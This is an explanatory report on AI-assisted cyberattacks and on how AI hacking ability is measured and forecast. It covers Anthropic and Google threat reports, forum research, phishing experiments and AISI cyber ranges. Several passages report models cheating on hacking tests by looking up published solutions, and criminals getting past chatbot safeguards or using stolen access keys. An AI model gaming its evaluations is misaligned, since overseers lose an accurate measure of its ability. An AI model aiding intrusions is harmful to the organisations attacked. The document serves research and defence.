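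Anthropic warned that these cases were its most notable ones and not typical misuse. They show what attackers can do with AI, but not how often they do it. Anthropic also analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. But this sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and those who only asked for something ordinary, such as a polite email in good French, were probably harder to catch.

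The *International AI Safety Report* found that no AI system had carried out a real attack alone. That was still broadly true of the cases Anthropic described in September, though only just. Some operations ran for hours or days with minimal human input, but people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic also cautioned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person had directed every step.

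The company wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The kinds of attack were familiar, but some of the flaws appear to have been new, so defenders may have had no patch for them. The Chinese-speaking group's system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month, and the hacktivist got into at least four websites through a flaw that nobody had documented.

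Attackers did all this with the ordinary Claude models that millions of people use for office work and programming, not with Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. One Russian-speaking criminal, who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. So the harm recorded so far is a poor guide to what the same people would do with a stronger model.

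### Google's view from the victims' side

Google can see some attackers' use of AI because it runs the Gemini models, and it learns about break-ins through Mandiant, a firm it owns that organisations call in afterwards. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, drew on both sources. That month, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

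A case in Google's September report shows how quickly a criminal can now set up a large operation. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, an attacker seeking money took over an organisation's cloud servers and gave an AI system a simple request and written instructions. In less than six hours, the AI agents planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of other people's login details, fixing problems without help as they arose.

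Most of the state activity in the same report was less dramatic. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a Chinese-linked group that used language models to research valuable targets and translate deceptive messages, and an Iranian group that used them to find email addresses. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* adds that North Korean operatives used AI to produce fake CVs and invent recruiters. Spies did all of this before AI, but they worked more slowly and often wrote poorer English.

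John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations had benefited. He is probably right, in which case counts of "AI-enabled attacks" will soon be a very poor measure of the risk AI adds.

By November Google had found attackers using AI agents to study new patches, which can reveal the flaws they repair, and build exploits before customers had installed the fix. Even so, Hultquist said attackers were mostly going after known flaws that nobody had fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. This supports the experts who want to start with ordinary repairs, but it also means an organisation that takes a month to install patches is in more danger than it was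 a year ago.

### Three governments in one autumn

In late 2026 several governments publicly blamed AI for attacks on their own systems, and the strength of their evidence varied.

The European Commission first detected an attack on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Most were working again by 19 November, when the Commission confirmed what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign". Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the EU's security team had recognised the attackers' tool, a freely available program that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own. The tool is fairly specific evidence of AI use, but it doesn't identify the attackers,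 because anyone can download it. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to both China and North Korea using it.

On 30 November, the Canadian government said it had found activity that "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools" (Khaleej Times, *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack*, 2026). The attackers had broken into the online system the foreign ministry uses to handle permits for controlled goods, including firearms. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents. Canada did not name the attackers or connect them with the attack on the Commission. It also said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly.

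On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the country's welfare and pensions system. Some of the department's services had gone offline the week before.

News reports listed these three cases together with other attacks from the same weeks, but that does not show that they were one AI-driven offensive. Some of the other attacks may have had nothing to do with AI. Help Net Security, for example, mentions intrusions at a US financial crimes agency and at the Czech government's digital services, but gives no sign that AI played a part in either. The attacks on the three governments all interrupted public services, partly because officials took systems offline to protect them.

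### What cybercriminals tell one another

The threat reports begin with attacks serious enough for a company to investigate. Ben Collier and his colleagues Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas instead studied what ordinary cybercriminals say to each other about AI.

Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related words in a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read and classified about 3,200 of these, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They chose some threads at random, some by topic and some with the help of a language model. The mixture mattered because the model mostly picked long discussions of AI-assisted programming, which alone would have given a misleading picture.

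Forum members were curious about the "dark AI" models sold for crime, but the researchers found almost no sign that anyone had succeeded with them. The best-known product, WormGPT, appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. The self-described developers of one such service eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get equally good results by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. Interest faded after early 2024.

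Forum members had more success with ordinary AI tools. They used chatbots mainly for routine business tasks, such as fixing generic code, designing logos and writing website text. AI had the largest effects on schemes that already relied on automation and made very little money per victim or per page, such as junk websites that earn advertising revenue, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even in these schemes, the benefits were mixed. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing potential victims to chatbots, because lonely people could now talk to a machine instead.

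Beginners gained surprisingly little. Experienced members often mocked those who posted AI-written malware, and users repeatedly said that you need to understand code already to notice when the AI has broken it. Most cybercriminals buy or copy tools that other people have made, so few need AI to write new ones.

The safeguards on mainstream models also seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. These obstacles would not stop a determined spy, but they make it hard to run a business that depends on misusing these models.

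Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026, by which time AI models had improved a great deal. Claude had become a standard programming aid on the forums, as it had in the software industry, but members still used it mostly for generic work. Members commonly posted that they had finished an AI-assisted project but could not make money from it. The researchers advised governments "don't panic".

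### Can both pictures be right?

Anthropic wrote that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners could do little with AI. These claims would conflict if they were about the same people, but they are mostly about different groups.

The researchers acknowledge that the forums, which are open to anyone, reveal little about closed groups, large gangs or states. People who have found a profitable use for AI also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the gains were large, somebody would be selling guides and services on the forums, as happened with earlier criminal innovations. This argument is strong for mass-market crime but weaker for a small group that makes more by attacking companies than it could by selling a guide.

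Several of the people in Anthropic's cases weren't beginners. One member of the Chinese-speaking group had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. Most of the cases are good evidence that AI lets a few capable people do the work of many, which fits what forum members said about needing skill to benefit. The ShinyHunters affiliates are the exception. Anthropic noted that the operators very often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. If that becomes common, the forum study will quickly go out of date.

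So far, AI seems to have changed sophisticated cybercrime and espionage much more than low-skill cybercrime. This is worse than it sounds, because a few capable groups can do more damage than thousands of people running junk websites.

### Does AI write better phishing emails?

Phishing is one of the few areas where researchers have run controlled experiments. The most quoted figures come from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which gave a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard ones. The underlying numbers do not show that AI is four and a half times as good as a human phisher.

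Both figures match the results of an experiment by Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing means sending a message tailored to one particular person. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many people clicked on the link in the email they received:

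| Type of email | Click rate |
| --- | --- |
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Tailored email by human experts | 54% |
| Tailored email by AI alone | 54% |
| Tailored email by AI with human help | 56% |

The 12% is the rate for generic emails. Human experts who tailored their messages did exactly as well as the AI. Tailored messages did much better than generic ones, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

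AI still matters here because it can tailor a message almost instantly, while an expert needs time to do it. A gang that sends the same clumsy message to a million people could now send each of them a personal one. A spy agency that already writes careful emails to a few diplomats would save some staff time with AI but probably get about the same number of clicks.

The sample was also small, averaging about 25 people per group, so a true click rate of 40% or 70% could easily have produced the observed 54%. The gap between 12% and 54% is too wide to be due to chance, but the experiment can't show whether AI is slightly better or slightly worse than a human expert. A click is also only the start of an attack, which the company's defences may still stop.

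### Why it is hard to say what AI did

Attribution normally means working out who carried out an attack. When attackers use AI, it also means working out how much the AI contributed. Investigators often struggle to do either.

An AI company can see its own users' requests and its model's replies, but not what attackers do with other companies' models. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could observe only the use of Claude, so it was extrapolating when it suggested that the campaign probably reflected how attackers use other leading models. AI companies also can't monitor open-weight models running on someone else's machines. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group that attacked US medical facilities ran its own model inside cloud systems it had hijacked.

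Stolen accounts make attackers harder to identify. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's access keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service. Such activity at first appears to the AI company to come from the legitimate customer. Anthropic also said that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because a lone activist can now run something that looks like the work of a state.

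Victims' records, by contrast, show which machines an intruder reached and what data was stolen, but rarely what software the intruder was running on their own computers. Unless the attackers leave a recognisable tool behind, as they reportedly did at the European Commission, the victim usually has to infer AI use from the attack's speed, scale or style.

Speed alone is weak evidence that attackers are using AI. Criminals were scanning the internet automatically long before language models existed, and Hughes and colleagues point out that most kinds of cybercrime were already heavily automated or built from ready-made parts. Specialised gangs also sell one another stolen access, which saves the buyer days of work. New flaws in widely used software can also cause a rush of attacks. In October 2026, according to BetaKit, Canada took some government websites offline to fix two vulnerabilities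 in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Attackers would have hurried to exploit flaws like those even without AI.

Accounts of even a single well-studied case can differ. SecurityWeek attributes the six-hour login theft in Google's September report to a criminal group called TeamPCP. ITPro and IT-Administrator leave the attacker unnamed and discuss TeamPCP separately. Since trade publications can differ this much over one report, newspaper claims that a particular group "used AI" deserve some caution.

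People also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. A minister whose department has lost data may be more comfortable blaming AI than the department's failure to install a patch. In Canada's case both explanations may be true, since the government said that AI helped attackers exploit well-known weaknesses.

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing an AI company's record of what its model did with the victim's record of what happened on its network. Google can sometimes do this when an attacker uses Gemini against one of Mandiant's clients. In other cases, AI companies and victims would have to share their records with each other or with a government agency. Victims often prefer to keep quiet, and in the 2025 espionage case, only Anthropic published its side of the evidence.

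## How is AI hacking ability measured?

Reports of real attacks show what attackers chose to do with AI, which may be much less than the models can do. Researchers test the models directly by giving them hacking tasks on computers the researchers control, where they can record every step and repeat the attempt. Some tests are collections of short tasks that each check one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack.

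A score on a set of short tasks is hard to interpret by itself, because 60% could be excellent on one set and poor on another. Many researchers therefore convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the method in March 2025 for software engineering, and others soon applied it to hacking. A model with a three-hour horizon might itself take ten minutes or all night to finish a three-hour task.

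### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR first timed people on its 228 software tasks. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and a program checked their work. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. Counting only successes probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest may have given up.

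Each model then attempts the same tasks, usually several times and without help, and the same program marks the results. Longer tasks are generally harder for the models too. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve for each model, an S-shaped curve that links its chance of success to the length of the task. The formula is:

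ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of t. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from five to ten minutes adds as much difficulty as going from five to ten hours. The values of α and β are those that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

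The horizons follow from the formula. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so log₂ t equals α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ t has to be lower by 1.39/β. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives almost exactly two, so the 80% horizon is two halvings shorter, or about 15 minutes. The whole curve looks like this:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
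| --- | --- |
| 7.5 minutes | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The same curve puts the 99% horizon at under 40 seconds. A fitted curve is unreliable that far out, but an hour-long horizon at 50% clearly doesn't mean that a model is reliable on hour-long jobs. The success rate behind a headline figure also matters, because in this example the horizon is four times as long at 50% as at 80%.

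A 50% success rate mostly reflects a model succeeding consistently on some tasks and failing consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same METR task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. If the same is true of hacking tasks, an attacker whose AI fails against one target would gain more by moving on to a different target than by trying again.

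Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of task length. It mostly does, but METR's tasks of between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They didn't study hacking tasks, so the same flat stretch may not exist there. The fitting method makes a smaller difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is hard to rule out.

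### Whose time counts?

In 2025 the software engineer Sean Peters applied the method to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He combined five sets of tasks, ranging from typing a single command to solving competition problems that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software.

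Part of that gap may reflect the skill of the people in the comparison. For each of the hardest problems, Peters used the time taken by the first team to solve it, and these were elite teams in international contests. An ordinary professional might have needed several times as long, and because a model's horizon is based on human solving times, the same model would then have had a longer one. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model and acknowledged that these estimates were rough. Each model also had only one attempt per task, which may be why a small, cheap model slightly outperformed the larger flagships.

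The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. Its main set of short tasks covers skills such as web hacking and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that require an expert. AISI has reported results on 70 of them, with five attempts each. Many of the tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to get into a small, self-contained system and prove it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

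In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI said it had timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focused on the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Evidence is scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of that length but reported human timings for only five. Collecting these timings is expensive because it means paying several skilled people to spend a day or two on each task, and some of those people will fail to complete it.

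A third study, by the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research, covered 291 tasks. Ten professional security experts took part and, according to the newsletter *Import AI 452*, calibrated the estimates of how long tasks take. This is better than Peters's approach but not the same as timing people on every task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. If Lyptus's curve had the slope in the worked example, that would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 47 minutes. Comparing Lyptus's hours with AISI's without converting them would make one group's models look far better than the other's.

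### How much may the model spend?

Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and developers charge by the token. Testers normally limit how many tokens a model can use, partly to control costs and partly to treat all models alike. This limit greatly affects the results.

AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates its standard horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Similarly, Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it had 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

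Low token limits reduce scores most on long tasks, which need more tokens. AISI found that an agent typically uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A model that runs out halfway through a long task gets the same score as one that made no progress. Task length is only a rough guide to token use, however. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5 million token limit.

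The increase Lyptus measured may be partly luck. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, describes the test with the larger token limit as a re-run of the tasks the model had failed. If so, the model got a second chance as well as more tokens. If attempts were independent, a second chance alone would multiply a 50% horizon by about 2.4, using the same slope as above. Lyptus measured a 3.4-fold increase, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Repeated attempts are usually far from independent, so the second chance probably had a smaller effect, but it still makes the 10.5-hour figure less reliable than the 3.1-hour one.

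AISI's comparison is less exposed to this problem because AISI tracks how many tokens each success took and calculates which successes a lower limit would have cut off. But its 14-hour horizon seems to depend on extending the curve past every task AISI had, since the longest task in the set in May took an expert 12 hours.

The method also can't calculate a horizon for a model that solves nearly everything, because it needs failures to locate the point where success drops off. AISI said in May that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates on its tasks were so high that it could not calculate horizons at all. The limit keeps the test usable and lets AISI compare new models with old ones. But it understates what all of them can do with more tokens, and an attacker with a valuable target has no reason to stop at 2.5 million.

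### Simulated networks

A model that does well on separate puzzles may still be unable to carry out a full attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Mahmoud Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved towards cyber ranges because public capture-the-flag puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

"The Last Ones" is the simulated company network that Adam Beaumont of AISI described. The attack has 32 steps and takes about 20 hours of expert work. The model starts with some access to the network, which no one defends. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

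In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million. Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

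A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did finish Cooling Tower. The table gives the published results for both ranges and for "Zero Energy", which came later.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
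| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The results do show that the models can finish these attacks, which no model could do before April.

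### Zero Energy

AISI wanted a harder range that would last longer, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the attacker's goal is to gain administrative control of the research part of its network. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted attack route. It also has protections that real companies use, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for the administrator and automated security software on its machines. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

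AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

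Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. News reports also mention that AISI spent five months building the range, but that doesn't indicate how long a human expert would need to break in.

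A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's standard test of short tasks. Under that limit, the run would have stopped long before it finished, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen before. They designed experiments to test their ideas about how the systems behaved, and built their own tools. This is stronger evidence of skill than the success count alone, because a model that merely recognised a familiar puzzle wouldn't need to experiment.

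### What makes the tests too easy?

The most important thing these tests leave out is human defenders. AISI's first two ranges did not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. Zero Energy's automated protection made it somewhat more realistic, but no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. In a real company, 15 hours is long enough for attentive staff to notice an intruder and shut it out. It is also about the time between closing and the next morning, so a company without a night shift may benefit less from this than it expects.

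In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported a success rate of 52% for GPT-6 Astra on tasks that test evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the newer model scored 100% and the older one 85%. On these tasks, skill at breaking in improved while skill at avoiding detection barely changed. Leaving defenders out of evaluations therefore distorts the results more than it would if the models were good at both. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

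Zero Energy was also less secure than AISI intended. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the security updates dated from before September 2026. More seriously, a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that starting inside a network is very different from breaking into one. AISI acknowledged that the models began from "assumed compromise".

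The mistake makes the result poor evidence that the models could have entered from outside. It does much less to weaken the claim that they can take over a protected network once they have a foothold, which is still a large part of an attack. AISI's own checks missed the mistake, and real companies also have unnoticed mistakes.

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The results therefore overstate what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could get from the models, though not what the models themselves can do. The harder the safeguards are to get around, the greater the overstatement. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for attackers who use an open-weight model or find a reliable way past the safeguards.

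Models can also score well by cheating. Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions to the puzzles several times, until he restricted their internet access. Looking up answers inflates a score, because someone hacking a real company has no published solution to find. Many of his tasks had probably also appeared in the models' training data. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Models at least couldn't search the web during Zero Energy, because AISI ran it with the internet off.

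### What makes them too hard, or simply uninformative?

Other features of the tests, such as token limits, hide some of what the models can do. For its short tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, while an attacker could spend months improving one. AISI also didn't measure how much better the Astra models would do with a person steering them, which is how nearly all the attackers in Anthropic's reports worked. These limits support AISI's description of its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do on that range, but the range had no defenders, so the results are not necessarily a floor for attacks on defended networks.

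Tests that have become too easy also understate ability, because a model can't score above 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and Irregular's short network-attack tasks produced the same score. A perfect score can't show how much harder a test the model could pass, or which of two perfect scorers is better. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, so that test can now compare them only on time and cost.

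The simplicity of the simulated networks could bias the results in either direction. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on, so the models faced fewer kinds of defence and had less to search through. But it also has no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that companies accumulate. A hospital with 20-year-old equipment may well be easier to break into than a new network that security specialists designed to resist attack.

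Evaluators can disagree even about the same model. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets", while AISI saw it take over a network that AISI also described as hardened. The two groups built different targets, and AISI's had a configuration mistake and lacked a protection. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, so a security manager can't tell from the word alone whether their own network resembles either target.

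Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. AISI plans to correct the configuration mistake and start future runs both inside and outside the network, which should show how much the Astra models' success depended on their head start.

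## How accurate have forecasts of AI hacking ability been?

Test results also make it possible to check forecasts. Since January 2024, several forecasters have either predicted a specific score on a specific test by a specific date or made other claims clear enough to compare with later events. When they were wrong, it was mostly because AI got better at hacking sooner than they expected.

Two of the forecasts concern Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest ran a public survey asking what the best AI score would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported the results from 421 participants. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted scores on the same test for the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people during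 2027.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC, January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | Anthropic detected the first reported campaign run largely by AI in September 2025 | Right |
| AI Digest survey, about January 2025 | Best Cybench score of 62% by the end of 2025 (median answer) | 82% | Too slow |
| Dean, April 2025 | Cybench scores of 80% by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026 | 82% in 2025, close to the maximum by April 2026 | Nearly right, then too slow |
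| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely "to 2027" | No known attacker has managed one, but models do much of the work alone in tests | Right so far about attackers, doubtful about ability |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Rivals will need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview | Three weeks on one measure, at most about five months on another | Too slow |
| AISI, before its first Zero Energy test | No model released in 2026 will solve the range | Two had solved it by 1 December 2026 | Too slow |

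### What the NCSC meant by "unlikely"

The NCSC assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase it uses for likelihood. "Almost certainly" means 95% to 100% (Bengio, Clare et al., October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*), and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%. Events the NCSC calls unlikely should therefore happen about three times in ten, so when one does happen, it is only weak evidence of bad forecasting.

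The NCSC's January 2024 forecast about advanced uses of AI was right, as far as anyone knows, but it covered only 11 months. The NCSC was much more confident in its main forecast, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Later in 2024, it said criminals were using AI to do this.

That forecast was hard to prove wrong. The NCSC had written that an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a new ransomware gang or a run of serious software flaws, so the forecast could have passed this test even if AI had contributed nothing.

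The NCSC made a riskier forecast about which attackers would benefit. For malware and exploits, it expected a "moderate uplift" for novices, from a low base, and a "minimal uplift" for organised crime. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on cybercrime forums gained little from AI, while most of the attackers in Anthropic's cases already had relevant skills. On the evidence so far, the NCSC seems to have expected too much for novices and too little for skilled criminals. This isn't certain, because the forums are weak evidence about closed groups and some of Anthropic's cases came after the two-year forecast period.

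The NCSC made a bolder claim in May 2025. It said the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. Whether this was right depends on how "fully automated", "end-to-end" and "advanced" are defined, and on how much human involvement counts.

No publicly known attack meets the whole description. The six-hour login theft in Google's September 2026 report came close, but the attacker had already taken over the cloud servers that the AI agents used, so the AI did not carry out the attack from end to end. Nobody directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but Joshua Saxe said basic precautions would have stopped them. If he is right, calling that attack "advanced" overstates it.

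The forecast looks weaker if "development" includes building a model that could carry out such an attack, even if nobody uses it. In April 2026 AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, end to end, given only a general goal. That ability is very close to what the NCSC had called unlikely 15 months earlier.

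But the forecast has not clearly failed. Being unable to rule something out is different from finding it. Irregular later saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on its fully hardened targets, and Zero Energy had no human defenders. The forecast has less than a month to run if "to 2027" means the start of that year.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. Read literally, that includes the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025.

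### The Cybench forecasts

When AI Digest ran its survey, the best Cybench score was 35%. The median participant expected it to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%, so participants foresaw a little over half of the improvement.

General scepticism about AI can't explain the error. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The same people were almost exactly right about two other tests. On one of them, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, they expected a best score of 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%.

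Epoch AI looked for explanations of the low forecasts in the few dozen responses that gave reasons. Some participants seem to have based their forecasts on how hard the puzzles looked, rather than on the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these could attract unwelcome attention. These participants were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, so they could have been right about the models' ability and still have forecast too low a score.

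Dean's forecast of 80% was close to the 82% outcome, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Dean was predicting the score of the best model inside any company, including unreleased models, and allowed ten tries at each puzzle with feedback on whether each answer was right. The 82% is a published score, and published Cybench scores normally count single attempts. Ten tries would have raised it, so the forecast was probably somewhat too low under Dean's rules. Dean also capped the model's costs at what a human would charge, which could have lowered the score a little.

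For abilities beyond Cybench's range, Dean used a 50% time horizon based on how long a team of five top professionals would need for a task. Dean assumed that a model able to solve Cybench's hardest puzzle, which took the fastest human team 25 hours, would have a horizon of five hours on real hacking. Dean divided by five because competition puzzles always have a solution, whereas real attackers may first try several approaches that fail.

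Dean expected this horizon to be 50 minutes in December 2025 and five hours in December 2026. No one has measured it directly, but assuming that a team of five works five times as fast as one person allows a rough comparison. In the Lyptus study, the best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for a single professional, which would be 36 minutes for the team, somewhat below Dean's forecast of 50 minutes. With the larger token limit, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, which would be about two hours for the team, far above the forecast.

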